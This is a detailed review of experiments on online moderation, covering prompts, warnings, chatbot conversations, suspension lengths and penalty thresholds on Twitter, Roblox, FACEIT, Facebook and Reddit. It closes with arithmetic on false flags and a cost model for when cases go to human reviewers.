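Users cancelled 11% of replies at their first prompt, and the rate fell with each further prompt, so prompts have less effect on the people who see them most often. However, people who went on to receive five or more prompts reacted to their first one much as people who received only one did. Katsaros and colleagues take this as a sign that even habitual offenders are open to a new kind of prompt, and recommend changing the wording and design from time to time.

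The experiment is weaker evidence about why the prompt worked. If it mainly stopped people from sending angry tweets they would regret, users should have deleted fewer tweets afterwards. They didn't, but users deleted about 18 tweets each for all sorts of reasons, so a small drop in regretted insults would not have shown up. The prompt could also have worked partly as a threat, by reminding users that Twitter was reading their replies. Separating the two explanations would require testing several versions of the prompt, and Twitter tested only one.

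### Whether people copy the abuse they see

People may insult others partly because they see others doing it. If so, preventing one insult would prevent further ones. On Twitter, 2.9% of the responses to prompted replies were offensive, compared with 3.1% of responses to qualifying replies in the control group. The difference fits this idea, but it is small and could plausibly be due to chance. The comparison also leaves out the replies that users cancelled, so the two groups of replies were no longer alike.

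*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials that tested the idea on much more content. In each trial, Nextdoor hid offensive content from half of the 100,000 users. The filter in the first trial acted only after somebody had reported a comment, when many people had already read it, and views of offensive comments fell by just 12%. In the second, Perspective scored each post and comment almost as soon as it appeared. The filter kept anything scoring 0.70 or more out of the newsfeed, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%.

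Users didn't write noticeably less offensive content in either trial, nor did they visit the site or post more often. The results for visits and ordinary posts are convincing because the samples were so large. The result for offensive writing is less convincing, at least in the first trial, where users wrote only about 0.012 offensive comments each in a month, so a 6% fall like the one on Twitter would have been far too small to detect.

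The filter gave the people who wrote the offensive posts no reason to change, because it did not notify them of a problem. Grüning and Katsaros cite an earlier Facebook study with a similar pattern, in which hiding comments did not change their authors' behaviour but deleting them with a notice did.

In the experiment in *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (2026), site-wide design changes meant to make users more curious slightly lowered the toxicity scores of their posts but not of their comments. An operator trying to stop harassment would care more about comments, because that is where users answer each other.

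### Warnings that an account could be suspended

*Short of Suspension* (Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) tested warnings on Twitter users who had reason to take them seriously. The researchers wanted people who used hateful language themselves and followed someone whom Twitter had just suspended. They found them as follows:

1. In July 2020 they downloaded 600,000 recent tweets containing words from a list of hateful terms, written by 38,444 users.
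2. They kept the 5,754 users whose accounts were less than seven months old, because Twitter seemed more likely to suspend new accounts, and saved their lists of followers.
3. Over the next two weeks, Twitter suspended 59 of these users.
4. The researchers looked through the followers for people who had used a listed term in at least 3% of their tweets over a month. After dropping suspended accounts with too few such followers, they had 4,327 people who followed 27 suspended users.

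They then randomly assigned each person to a control group or to one of six messages. In every message, the sender named the suspended account, said they suspected hateful language was the reason, and warned that the same could happen to the recipient. The six messages formed three pairs, each with a stronger and a weaker version. One pair varied how harmful a suspension sounded, another how credible the threat was, and the third how legitimate the sender seemed. In the weaker version of the third pair, the sender admitted to not knowing much about Twitter. The messages were public tweets from accounts with about 100 followers.

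In the following week, the share of tweets with a hateful term fell by 0.7 percentage points among people who had received any warning, a drop of about 10% from the earlier average of 7%. For someone who tweeted eight times a day, the sample average, that is roughly one fewer hateful tweet every two or three weeks. The researchers found no effect over four weeks.

Press reports made the findings sound firmer than they were. NDTV reported that more politely phrased warnings reduced hateful tweets by 15 to 20% and that the effect lasted a month. The paper suggests a reduction of that size for one message, the version with the more legitimate sender, but the differences between the messages could easily be due to chance. The researchers predicted that the stronger version of each pair would work better, and the data did not confirm this for any pair. They did not set out to test politeness.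 There is therefore little evidence that polite wording works better, and the reduction in hateful tweets is clear only for the first week.

The results don't fit deterrence theory very well either. If fear of losing an account had changed people's behaviour, the two messages that stressed that loss should have done well. They did worst, and neither had a clear effect on its own. Yildirim and colleagues suggest that the warnings may instead have made people think about their language, which is how a prompt is supposed to work.

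The researchers counted tweets containing terms from a fixed list, so, as in the Twitter experiment, a user who switched to an unlisted insult would have seemed to improve. Of the 4,327 followers in the study, 1,889 came from the same suspended account, so the results depend heavily on one group of Twitter users.

Unlike these messages about somebody else's suspension, a normal platform warning is about the recipient's own offence and comes from the company that can carry out the threat. Both differences should make it more effective, but a warning from a large company could also provoke more anger than one from a stranger. The researchers found no sign of a backlash in any of their tests, though they couldn't test an official warning. They also suggest not naming the suspended user in messages to followers, in case the suspension for hate speech was a mistake.

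### Rebukes from strangers and reports to Twitter

A message can affect people without threatening them. Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, looked for white men on Twitter who had aimed a racist slur at another user, and excluded those who seemed to be talking to friends. He then replied to the men from accounts he controlled, reminding them that such language hurts real people. The accounts posed as white or Black men and had either almost no followers or about 500.

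Only one of the four kinds of account clearly reduced use of the slur. Men who received the rebuke from a white account with many followers used the slur 0.26 fewer times a day over the next week than the control group. Over a month, the reduction averaged 0.11 a day, with about half of the total reduction coming in the first week. After two months there was no clear effect.

The experiment had only 242 subjects, about 50 in each group, so these numbers are imprecise. Munger had at least predicted that this kind of account would do best. Among the 84 men who showed their real name or photo, though, a rebuke from a Black account with few followers increased use of the slur by 0.28 a day. That result rests on fewer than 20 people in each group and may well be due to chance, but it is a reason to check any message for backlash before sending it to millions of users.

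Munger had also planned to rebuke people who used misogynist slurs. He dropped the plan because so many people used the slurs affectionately with friends that he couldn't identify the harassment. A company that sends warnings automatically can't read users' past conversations one by one to exclude friends, as he did.

Jiménez-Durán (2021), in *The Economics of Content Moderation*, tested the effect of reporting abusive tweets. Over two months he collected 6,000 tweets, each from a different user and nearly all containing slurs about disability, and reported a random half of them to Twitter. Reporting made Twitter about two thirds more likely to remove a tweet within three weeks, but the increase was only 1.4 percentage points.

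Users whose tweets were reported didn't become less active or clearly less hateful. The share of their later tweets that were hateful was 1.8% lower than in the control group, which could easily be chance. Jiménez-Durán concludes that moderation does not seem to moderate users. The experiment can't really support that conclusion, because most of the reported users never faced any moderation. Besides the extra removals, Twitter told him that it had found violations by another 6.6% of the accounts he reported, which may have led to penalties he couldn't see, such as a temporary lock. Even if everyone affected had stopped posting hate, the average would have fallen by only about 8%.

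Users who had received the reported tweets as replies did change their behaviour, spending an estimated 10% more time on Twitter over the next three weeks, or about ten more minutes a week. The increase was 13% when annotators had judged the tweet to be an attack. An operator who measures only whether offenders reform would miss this benefit.

A survey of 3,000 American Twitter users in the same paper found that the typical respondent thought Twitter acted on 36% of hateful tweets. The true figure was between 4% and 9%, depending on how strictly one defines hate. If people already overestimate the chance of a penalty this much, a general reminder that Twitter punishes hate may add little fear, and telling them the true odds could even reduce it. A warning about the recipient's own message avoids this problem because it shows that the platform noticed the message.

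### Chatbots that talk to people about their comments

Moderators rarely have time to reason with the people whose comments they remove, who are often hostile. A language model can keep replying however long or hostile the conversation gets, so researchers have tried using one instead. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, worked with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities between August 2023 and April 2024. They invited 7,393 people to chat with a bot. Each had recently had a comment removed by moderators that Perspective had also scored as toxic. The researchers randomly assigned the 893 who agreed to either a conversation or a control group that received no further messages.

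In the first version of the experiment, bots asked users why they had written the removed comment. One bot then explained what was wrong with it, another told stories about the harm such comments do, and a third appealed to the community's norms and rules. Many users found these bots condescending. In the second version, the bots were more casual and did not discuss the removed comment. They began by asking either what makes an online conversation productive or whether the user had ever behaved online in a way they weren't proud of.

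| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the invitation | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with hostility | 29% | 11% |
| Conversations with self-reflection | 12% | 34% |
| Effect on the share of users with another removed comment | −2.4 points (−13.2 to +8.4) | +0.2 points (−8.0 to +8.5) |

Some conversations with the bot were surprisingly thoughtful. One user wrote about how their upbringing had taught them always to push back, and others asked for advice and thanked the bot. But over the four weeks after their comments were removed, people who had chatted did not behave measurably better than the control group. Chatting had no clear effect on the average toxicity of their comments, the share that were toxic, further removals or how much they commented. The second version also tracked suspensions by Reddit and found no difference.

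This is good evidence that kind words to a bot don't predict much about later behaviour. People may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, or they may have meant it and lapsed in the next argument. Foote and colleagues favour a third explanation, that the people who had good conversations rarely wrote toxic comments anyway. Users with a more toxic history did tend to have more hostile conversations.

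The experiment is weaker evidence that chatbots have no effect at all. About 60% of the control group in the second version had another comment removed within the month. The conversations could have cut that by eight percentage points without the experiment detecting it, and that would be a larger relative improvement than the one from Twitter's prompt. In the first version, the control group also learned from the invitation that an algorithm had flagged their comments as toxic. That version therefore measured the effect of adding a conversation to this notice, not the combined effect of the two.

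The conversations were also short, with a typical user sending three messages, and the bots ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Current models would probably hold better conversations, but participation would still be a problem, because about seven in eight people declined to talk and those who accept are probably not the worst offenders.

### Criticisms of prompts

Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms*, collected objections to prompts in workshops with 18 people. The participants were design researchers, experts on online hate, volunteer moderators and people who had sent messages they later regretted. They discussed an imaginary phone keyboard that would react to toxic messages as the user typed. Their objections are predictions, but the Twitter experiment has data on some of them.

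Several participants worried about prompts on harmless messages, such as banter. By the annotators' standard, 5% of Twitter's prompts were wrong, or more than 10,000 in six weeks. The real number may be higher, because the annotators saw only two tweets per case and could easily have mistaken teasing between friends for abuse. But a user can dismiss a wrong prompt with one click, and the prompted group didn't reply less often overall. This error rate seems acceptable for a prompt, though it would be much harder to defend if each flag counted toward a ban.

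Warner and colleagues are more concerned about which groups receive mistaken prompts. If the software often misjudges how a group talks, its members may slowly change their language to satisfy it, even though no rule forbids the way they talk. The Twitter results can't show whether this happens, because an average over 219,052 people could hide a large effect on a small group, and Katsaros and colleagues don't break the results down by dialect or identity. The concern is reasonable, given that some commercial classifiers score a sentence as more hateful when it contains the word "gay". An operator could check by comparing how often different groups receive prompts on messages that their own members consider harmless.

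Prompts that suggest new wording could make this worse. In the lab experiment in *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (2026), a language model assessed each comment before it appeared and suggested changes if it wasn't humble enough. The writer could accept the suggestion, adapt it or post the original. Asking people to sound humble goes well beyond asking them not to insult anyone. Some groups argue more bluntly than others without meaning any harm, and a platform that used such prompts would favour one style of argument.

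The workshops also predicted that users would learn the limit of what is allowed and stay just within it. The Twitter data partly support this, since in 18% of revised replies users only masked a swear word. That is about 4% of all prompted replies, far fewer than the 17% that users cancelled or made milder. Evasion probably grows with practice, though, and six weeks may have been too short to show this. One workshop participant suggested that frustrated users would switch to voice messages, which a text classifier can't read.

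Some users might even enjoy a prompt. Moderators in the workshops expected people to compete for the highest toxicity score and share screenshots of the results. Others thought that a harasser would take the prompt as confirmation that the message would hurt. Twitter's prompt showed no score, so the experiment says little about competition, but leaving the score out is an easy precaution. On the second point, users made only 3% of revised replies more offensive, so few people seem to have taken the prompt as a challenge. (Warner and colleagues themselves add that a recipient who knows about the prompts may see a message sent in spite of one as more deliberate.)

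Participants doubted that a prompt would affect determined or organised harassers, and Emily Short of Spirit AI thought the same about soft methods in games. The Twitter finding that frequent offenders reacted to their first prompt like everyone else is mildly encouraging, but someone who writes five nasty replies in six weeks is not necessarily part of a campaign. Campaigns can also avoid prompts unintentionally, because no single message has to be toxic. One moderator described hundreds of people each sending the same target three messages a month.

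At the other extreme, some people don't know they are breaking a norm. Telling them the rules in advance may work as well as a prompt, and it needs no classifier. Katsaros and colleagues cite an experiment in which displaying the rules of Reddit's science forum made new members more likely to follow them. Grüning and Katsaros cite another, on Nextdoor, in which a single screen of guidelines reduced the number of comments members reported.

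None of these experiments took place in game chat. Prompts might reduce abuse more there, because players are often angry for a minute or two and then forget about it. They could also be more of a nuisance, since a player who has to dismiss a box before alerting a teammate may lose the round. A warning for abuse can wait until the match is over. According to Warner and colleagues, the dating app Tinder uses prompts in private chats, asking senders to think twice because their match may find the language disrespectful. A company that wants to know whether prompts work in its own chat could repeat Twitter's experiment, but improve it by having people judge a sample of messages from both groups without knowing which group each came from. That way, a user who merely learns to evade the classifier by changing spellings doesn't count as a success.

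## Penalties for repeat offences and where to set the threshold

A user can dismiss a mistaken prompt but not a day-long ban, so many operators wait for several flags before penalising anyone, and then start with a mild penalty.

### The ladders at FACEIT and Roblox

FACEIT runs competitive matches of the shooter Counter-Strike and uses a program called Minerva to assess players' chat. According to FACEIT's *verbal_abuse/spam FAQ*, a player first gets a warning. Continued abuse leads to a "cooldown", a 24-hour ban, and any further incident brings another 24 hours. FACEIT describes the threshold for a cooldown as "quite high" and false positives as "infrequent", but gives no figure for either.

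Roblox counts the messages its chat filter detects. According to Roblox's *Why am I getting warnings in chat?*, a user who repeatedly tries to send such messages gets a notice, or "nudge", to stop. If they continue, Roblox mutes them briefly, and each further violation brings a longer mute. The last steps are suspending or banning the account. Roblox's *Safety Snapshot* of February 2026 reports that mutes can now last from five minutes to several days, up from a maximum of 30 minutes. A muted user loses access to chat but can still play.

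The usual argument for escalating penalties is that people who carry on after a warning know what they are doing. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), based on interviews with moderation professionals, defends responsive enforcement on these grounds, arguing that users who still break the rules after a chance to change are showing their intent, which can justify penalties as harsh as banning a device. This argument depends on the flags being correct. A user warned over a harmless message has not learned which rule to follow, and another wrong flag is not evidence of intent.

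FACEIT has since made its penalty ladder less mechanical. From 5 August 2026, it judges most offences on the act, what happened in the match and the player's record. It tolerates a single outburst but acts on the same behaviour across several rounds or matches. Every ban now comes with a probation period that continues after the ban ends. A new offence during probation can bring a heavier penalty, and repeat offenders get longer probation. FACEIT doesn't publish how long bans for abuse last, but Dust2.us' *FACEIT rolls outs 5-year bans for cheating in policy update* puts the minimum at three days, or seven for severe toxicity.

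A few offences have no persistence threshold. FACEIT bans players the first time for unambiguous slurs, attacks on identity and credible threats of real violence, regardless of context or history. A threshold would be hard to justify for these offences, because a player might have to receive three death threats before anything happened. But most of the lines that ToxBuster labelled as threats were not threats, so an operator with a rule like this needs somebody to read the message before the ban. FACEIT promises that a member of staff will review appeals, but that happens after the ban.

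### How many wrong flags an innocent user collects

Suppose a user sends 500 messages a week, none of them abusive, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable messages. The user can expect λ = 500 × 0.001 = 0.5 wrong flags a week. If every message has the same small chance of a wrong flag, independently of the others, the Poisson distribution gives a close approximation:

chance of at least one flag = 1 − e^(−λ) = 39%

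chance of at least three flags = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2) = 1.4%

The terms in the bracket cover the weeks with no flags, one flag and two flags. Penalising users at the first flag would punish this user in about two weeks out of five, compared with about one week in seventy at a threshold of three flags.

| Acceptable messages wrongly flagged | Expected flags a week | At least 1 flag | At least 3 flags | At least 10 flags |
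|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 39% | 1.4% | almost never |
| 1% | 5 | 99% | 88% | 3% |
| 2% | 10 | almost always | 99.7% | 54% |

At a risk of 1.4% a week, this user has a 53% chance of getting three wrong flags in at least one week over a year. A community with 100,000 such users would wrongly penalise about 1,400 of them every week.

The 0.1% false positive rate is also optimistic. Roblox reported 1% for its voice-chat classifier in 2025, and a text classifier with that rate would give the second row of the table. Roblox also trains its systems to avoid misses rather than false positives. That makes more sense for a filter that only masks messages than for a count that leads to suspensions, but an operator can set a separate flag threshold for each. It could mask a message that scores 0.6, for example, without adding it to the sender's record.

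The last row shows the result for a user whose dialect or slang raises the error rate to 2%. Published tests have found that error rates differ between groups of speakers. At 2%, this user is almost certain to get three or more flags in any week, and the third arrives after about two days on average. A persistence threshold protects people from random errors because these rarely affect the same person three times. But a classifier that misclassifies a word will do so every time that person uses it, so the third flag is hardly better evidence than the first. The ladder adds to the harm because each new mistake brings a longer penalty than the last.

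Raising the threshold for everyone would protect this user, but it would have to rise to 18 flags to bring their weekly risk back down to 1.4%. A harasser could then collect 17 correct flags every week and never face a penalty.

It would be better to deal with the repetition directly. An operator could count ten flags for the same word as one, or have a moderator read a few of the flagged messages before the count has any effect. Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues found that a small group of users sent most of the masked messages in their recordings of Roblox chat. They recommend that Roblox move users who pass a certain number of flags to a slower, more accurate model that analyses whole conversations, perhaps with human help, and keep monitoring them from one game to the next. Users whose dialect had been misread would then have their messages checked more accurately instead of being banned,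 at least if the slower model can interpret the dialect.

People who write more also get more wrong flags. At the 0.1% error rate, a user who sends 5,000 messages in a week has an 88% chance of at least three wrong flags. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) found that abusive accounts were 3.1% of all accounts but wrote 33.3% of all comments, many of them harmless, and concluded that banning these accounts in bulk would remove a lot of worthwhile conversation from Reddit. Counting flags per thousand messages would be fairer to talkative people, but it would let a harasser dilute ten insults with a lot of small talk, which does nothing for the person insulted. A sensible rule might use the flag rate to decide whose record to review, and the messages themselves to decide the penalty.

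### How long a flag should count

Strike systems on the large platforms take past offences into account when setting penalties. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes YouTube's system, which starts with a warning. Each strike after that temporarily restricts what the user can post, and YouTube terminates the channel after three strikes within 90 days. On Facebook, strikes two to six temporarily block particular features, and later strikes stop the user from posting for increasingly long periods.

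An operator can't apply a video platform's limit of three strikes in 90 days to automatic flags in chat without adjusting it. An innocent user who sends 500 messages a week, 0.1% of which are wrongly flagged, can expect 6.4 wrong flags in 90 days and has a 95% chance of at least three. The threshold would have to rise to 13 to keep the risk of a wrongful penalty near 1.4%. The problem is smaller on video platforms because a strike there usually follows an upload, and most people upload far fewer than 500 videos a week.

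Letting offences expire quickly suits the many people who offend only once. One professional in *Content Moderation Futures* proposed giving users about 24 hours to undo what they did before a strike counts. Another, who had studied reoffending, agreed that most violators are not repeat offenders. The proposal works for a comment that its author can still delete, but in a match the other players have already read an insult by the time its author regrets it, although an apology might partly make up for it.

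A short memory also lets people harass slowly without penalty. If the threshold is three flags a week, someone who gets two every week can continue indefinitely, with about a hundred flagged messages a year. FACEIT's probation is a reasonable solution because it lengthens the memory only for people who already have a confirmed offence. For that to be fair, an operator has to delete flags that turn out to be wrong. Roblox warns users that it may not be able to reverse short mutes immediately, even mistaken ones. A mistaken five-minute mute does little harm by itself, but it could make the next mute longer if it stays on the record.

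A high threshold exposes targets to more abuse. On average, a harasser sends *k* ÷ recall abusive messages before reaching *k* flags. Three flags therefore take about four messages at a recall of 80%, but 13 at ToxBuster's recall of 23% for threats. The abuse can also affect many people. Batchelor reports in *FaceIt asking players to help train Minerva AI in fairly tackling toxicity* that 4% of chat messages on FACEIT were toxic in the first month of Minerva's use, but that they affected more than 40% of matches. Someone who insults a different opponent in each match may spoil several matches before the third flag, and those opponents won't know that the system is counting flags.

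Arithmetic alone cannot determine the correct threshold, because it depends on how an operator weighs one unjust ban against some number of further insults. Players on FACEIT seem to have understood this. FACEIT's chief executive, Niccolo Maisto, said that one of their main worries about Minerva was that they didn't know who was setting the threshold.

### Longer suspensions on Roblox

Once a user passes the threshold, the operator has to choose a penalty, and little research guides that choice. *Predictive Response Optimization* found no literature on how systems for reducing abuse should choose between several penalties under constraints. The best evidence on the length of suspensions comes from two large experiments that Gleason, Leavitt and Daly ran while they worked at Roblox, reported in *In Suspense About Suspensions?* (2025).

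The experiments lasted 26 days in July and August 2024 and covered users aged 13 and over. In one, 511,304 users with their first violation in a month were randomly assigned a suspension of one hour or one day. In the other, 262,745 users with their second violation in a month received a suspension of one day or three days. The researchers excluded the most serious offences.

| Share who broke the rules again | First violation: 1 hour | First violation: 1 day | Second violation: 1 day | Second violation: 3 days |
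|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of the experiment | 27.0% | 25.2% | 47.2% | 43.4% |
| Within 7 days | 20.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 14 days | 30.8% | 29.0% | 53.9% | 50.1% |
| Within 21 days | 38.6% | 37.4% | 63.0% | 60.1% |

(The later rates are higher than the overall rate because they include only users whom the researchers could follow for that long. Someone suspended two days before the end had little time to reoffend.)

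Longer suspensions had a small but reliable effect, reducing reoffending by 6.7% after a first violation and by 8.1% after a second. To stop one person from reoffending during the experiment, Roblox had to suspend about 55 first offenders for a day rather than an hour, or about 26 second offenders for three days rather than one.

Part of the effect may only be a delay in reoffending. Gleason and colleagues measured from the start of the suspension, so users suspended for longer had less time to offend on that account. If those users had also learned something from the longer suspension, the gap between the groups should have kept growing after it ended. Instead, it shrank from 1.9 percentage points after one week to 1.2 after three weeks in the first experiment, and from 4.7 to 2.9 in the second. The later figures cover only some of the users in the earlier ones, so the comparison is rough,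 but many users in the longer-suspended groups seem to have eventually reoffended too. Gleason and colleagues likewise conclude that the deterrent effect fades quickly, but stress that some of it remained after three weeks.

Many suspended users probably kept playing. After the one-hour suspension had ended but while the one-day suspension was still in force, reoffending was only 33% lower in the one-day group. If nobody had been able to get around the suspension, it would have been 100% lower. The researchers think users switched to other accounts, which Roblox had linked to the same person for the analysis. The longer suspension didn't clearly reduce the total time people spent on Roblox in either experiment. That suits a company worried about losing customers, but it also means that many of the suspensions weren't much of a punishment. FACEIT says its bans apply to the person and forbid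 the use of any other account, but it can enforce this only when it recognises the person.

Gleason and colleagues report that longer suspensions work best on people with a clean record. In the first experiment, a day instead of an hour cut reoffending by 12.6% among users with no earlier violation on record, by 9.0% among those with one to four, and by 4.4% among those with five or more. These percentages are relative to very different starting points:

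| Earlier violations | 1-hour suspension | 1-day suspension | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 11.2% | −1.6 points |
| 1 to 4 | 20.9% | 19.0% | −1.9 points |
| 5 or more | 41.5% | 39.7% | −1.8 points |

For every hundred people suspended, the longer suspension therefore prevented about the same number from reoffending in each group. This gives operators no reason to reserve long suspensions for beginners, particularly as beginners responded by playing 5.1% less, while frequent offenders showed no clear change. There is also little evidence here that the upper steps of a penalty ladder will reform the worst offenders. Half of the users with at least five earlier violations who received three-day suspensions broke the rules again before the experiment ended.

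Every case began with a report from another user, which classifiers and human moderators then reviewed. These cases were probably more reliable than a run of automatic flags would be, and a user suspended for a harmless slang word may react more angrily and be less likely to reform than one suspended for actual abuse. Everyone in the experiments was penalised, so the experiments can't show whether an hour's suspension is better than a warning or no penalty. Users may also sleep through an hour's suspension, although everyone had to acknowledge a notice before using the account again.

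Roblox's short time-outs from text chat are a different penalty, and the evidence for them is weaker. Roblox reported that in "recent experiments", notices and time-outs in text chat reduced filtered messages by 5% and penalties that followed abuse reports by 6%. The second figure is more informative, because a user who learns to get around the filter can still annoy other players into reporting them. But the company did not give the number of users, the length of the experiments or the margin of error. It also tested the notices and time-outs together, so the notices alone may have caused both reductions.

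### Facebook comments on either side of a cut-off

Experiments that leave some abusive users without consequences are awkward to run, because other people have to read what those users write. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, avoided the need for such an experiment by using data from Facebook, where Cheng worked. They studied 412 million public comments by American adults from the summer of 2022, and one classifier, which scores comments for violence and incitement.

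Facebook had two thresholds. It hid comments above the lower one from anyone who had not chosen to see all comments. It deleted comments above the higher one and warned their authors. If an author had a recent violation, it also suspended them from posting for 24 hours.

The researchers used a method called regression discontinuity, which here compares users whose comments scored just above the deletion threshold with users whose comments scored just below it. The comments hardly differ, and the users are probably similar too, so which side of the threshold a comment falls on is close to random. If the first group behaves better afterwards than the second, the deletion is the likely reason.

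In practice the line is blurred, because Facebook also deleted some comments below the threshold after user reports and spared some above it. The researchers therefore divided one jump by another:

effect of a deletion = jump in later violations ÷ jump in the chance of deletion

Suppose the chance of deletion rises from 20% to 70% at the threshold, and authors whose comments fall just above it commit 0.06 fewer later violations on average than those just below. Crossing the threshold changes the outcome for only half of the comments, so a deletion reduces later violations by 0.06 ÷ 0.5, or 0.12, on average.

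In the week after a deletion and warning, Facebook hid or deleted 0.12 fewer comments by people without a recent violation, compared with an average of 0.23 for people just below the threshold. That fall of about half is far larger than any prompt or warning on Twitter achieved. People also wrote about 4.6 fewer comments and posts, from an average of 13, so some of the improvement came from people saying less. Violations per comment fell by roughly a quarter.

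In the study by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, the effect on rule-breaking seems to fade over a few weeks, as on Roblox. The reduction was 0.12 violations over the first week and 0.19 over all four, so the last three weeks added less than the first week alone. If the effect had continued at full strength, the four-week reduction would have been about 0.47, well above the upper end of the plausible range (0.29). The researchers call the effect long-lasting because it was still clear after 28 days, but the 28-day figure is a running total that includes the first week's reduction.

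People with a recent violation, who were also suspended from posting for a day, improved by a similar amount. They had 0.11 fewer violations in the first week after the suspension and 0.28 fewer over four weeks. The uncertainty ranges for the two groups overlap widely, and the groups differed to begin with, so comparing them can't show what the suspension added to the warning.

At the lower threshold, hiding a comment had no clear effect on its author, even in a one-week analysis of more than 700,000 people. Nobody told these authors that their comments had been hidden, and Nextdoor's silent filter had no clear effect either. Hiding an insult quietly is enough if an operator only wants fewer people to see it, but to improve behaviour the operator has to tell users what it has done.

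Deletion also seemed to improve other people's behaviour. In threads with up to 20 earlier comments, it reduced later violations by other users by 0.88 per thread. A typical thread just below the threshold went on to have 1.5 violations in all. The effect is surprisingly large, because comments that weren't deleted were usually hidden, and most people don't see hidden comments. The true figure could be as low as 0.22. In longer threads, the data were too noisy to show an effect.

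These results apply only to comments near the thresholds. They don't show what would happen if a company deleted everything above 0.5, or how someone who posts a blatant death threat reacts to a deletion. But comments near the threshold are the ones that matter to a company considering a small change to it. As in the Twitter experiment, the outcome measure depended partly on automatic moderation, so people who learned to phrase their threats differently would look reformed.

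Automated warnings may even have an advantage over warnings from moderators. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) found that Reddit users complied more and censored themselves less after a bot removed their content than after a moderator did. Its explanation is that users see a bot as applying a rule but feel personally judged by a moderator. Bots may also handle simpler cases, such as a missing tag, where complying is easy. For the most serious violations, removal reduced participation but didn't make users follow the rules, and the study recommends account penalties that increase in steps.

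### FACEIT's figures for Minerva

FACEIT developed Minerva with Google Cloud and Jigsaw, the company behind Perspective, and let it act without human involvement from August 2019. According to Taylor, in *New community management AI from FaceIt bans 20,000 players in trail run*, Minerva took a few seconds after each match to decide on a warning or a ban. In its first six weeks it issued 90,000 warnings and 20,000 bans for abuse and spam. FACEIT's best-known claim is that toxic messages fell by 20%. Kerr (2019), in *FACEIT and Google-designed 'Admin AI' bans 20,000 toxic CS:GO players*, reports a fall from 2,280,769 in August to 1,821,723 in September.

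If Minerva caused that fall, warnings and short bans work about three times as well as Twitter's prompt. But FACEIT compared two months, and other things changed between them too. August is a day longer than September, so the fall in toxic messages per day was 17.5%. Students also go back to school in September, and if people played fewer matches that month, they would have sent fewer messages of every kind. FACEIT could have ruled this out by publishing the total number of messages for each month, but the news reports give only the number of toxic ones.

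FACEIT was also removing suspicious accounts by other means. GINX TV's *FACEIT reveal Minerva AI admin in fight against toxicity* reports that FACEIT required more than 250,000 of them to verify a phone number, and that in the same two months it blocked 50,000 before they could play. Nobody knows how many toxic messages those accounts would have sent. In a randomised experiment, the new check would have affected both groups equally, so its effect would have cancelled out.

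Minerva also did the counting, so evasive spellings could have lowered the total here too. FACEIT was constantly checking and improving the model, and any adjustment it made between August and September could also have lowered the total.

Some of FACEIT's other figures are consistent with Minerva having a real effect. The number of players who sent toxic messages fell by only about 8%, so if the periods match, the average sender sent about 13% fewer. This would be expected if warnings and bans mostly reached the heaviest offenders. Minerva could still account for nearly all of the fall in toxic messages or very little of it.

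The totals of 90,000 warnings and 20,000 bans don't show that nearly four in five people stopped after a warning. Some players may have received several bans, some were warned only days before the count ended, and others may have carried on below a threshold that FACEIT calls high. Minerva marked about 4.1 million messages as toxic in August and September, which is dozens for every warning or ban.

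Ban totals are even less informative about behaviour. bo3.gg's *FACEIT Issues Over 151,000 Bans for Toxic Behavior in a Year* (2026) reports 151,682 bans in twelve months and a 169% rise in weekly penalties. Penalties rose because FACEIT had hired more people to handle complaints and introduced a better reporting system, so players' behaviour may not have changed.

FACEIT could have learned much more from the data it already had. If Minerva gave each player a score, some players would have finished a match just above the warning threshold and others just below it. FACEIT could have compared how these two groups behaved over the following weeks, which would have repeated the Facebook study in game chat without withholding any penalties.

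## Which cases go to a human, and whether the human corrects the machine

In spring 2023, Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month (Lykouris and Weng, *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, 2024). That is four million posts per reviewer per month, so an operator has to choose carefully which cases people see. Choosing carefully doesn't help if the reviewers then approve whatever the software suggests.

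### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that a message is abusive, *r* the cost of a review, *F* the cost of a false positive and *M* the cost of a miss. If the reviewer is never wrong, the operator's options have these expected costs:

- leave the message alone: *p* × *M*
- penalise the sender automatically: (1 − *p*) × *F*
- send the case to a reviewer: *r*

A review costs less than leaving the message alone if *p* is above *r*/*M*, and less than an automatic penalty if *p* is below 1 − *r*/*F*. The review band is therefore:

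*r*/*M* < *p* < 1 − *r*/*F*

For *r* = 1, *M* = 10 and *F* = 20, the band runs from 0.10 to 0.95. If "you're dead next round" has a 0.74 probability of being abusive, the expected loss is 7.4 for leaving it alone, 5.2 for an automatic penalty and 1 for a review.

The band of cases sent to a human should differ between offences and between penalties. If a review counts as a loss of 1 and missing a serious threat as a loss of 100, a reviewer should see any message with more than a 1% chance of being such a threat. If a wrongful permanent ban counts as 200, software should ban people on its own only when the chance that they committed the offence is above 99.5%. If software only masks a message and a mistake counts as 1, there is no band, because a review is as great a loss as the mistake it might prevent.

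Real reviewers make mistakes. If they get a share *e* of both abusive and acceptable messages wrong, a review costs *r* + *e* × (*p* × *M* + (1 − *p*) × *F*), and the band shrinks:

| Reviewer's error rate | Review band |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 to 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.27 to 0.89 |
| 20% | 0.42 to 0.83 |
| 30% | 0.54 to 0.76 |

At an error rate of 42.5%, the band disappears. It also disappears if the reviewer always agrees with the software, however accurate the reviewer would be alone, because the operator then pays for a review that never changes the decision.

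A full queue has a similar effect, since each review delays another one. Large platforms are likely to have full queues, given that Tonneau and colleagues' simulated review system needed thousands of moderators for hate speech alone. An operator can allow for this by raising *r* until the staff can review all the cases they are sent. At *r* = 3 the band runs from 0.30 to 0.85. Cases near 0.67, where leaving the message alone and penalising the sender have equal expected harm, are the last to drop out of review.

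### Scores that are not probabilities

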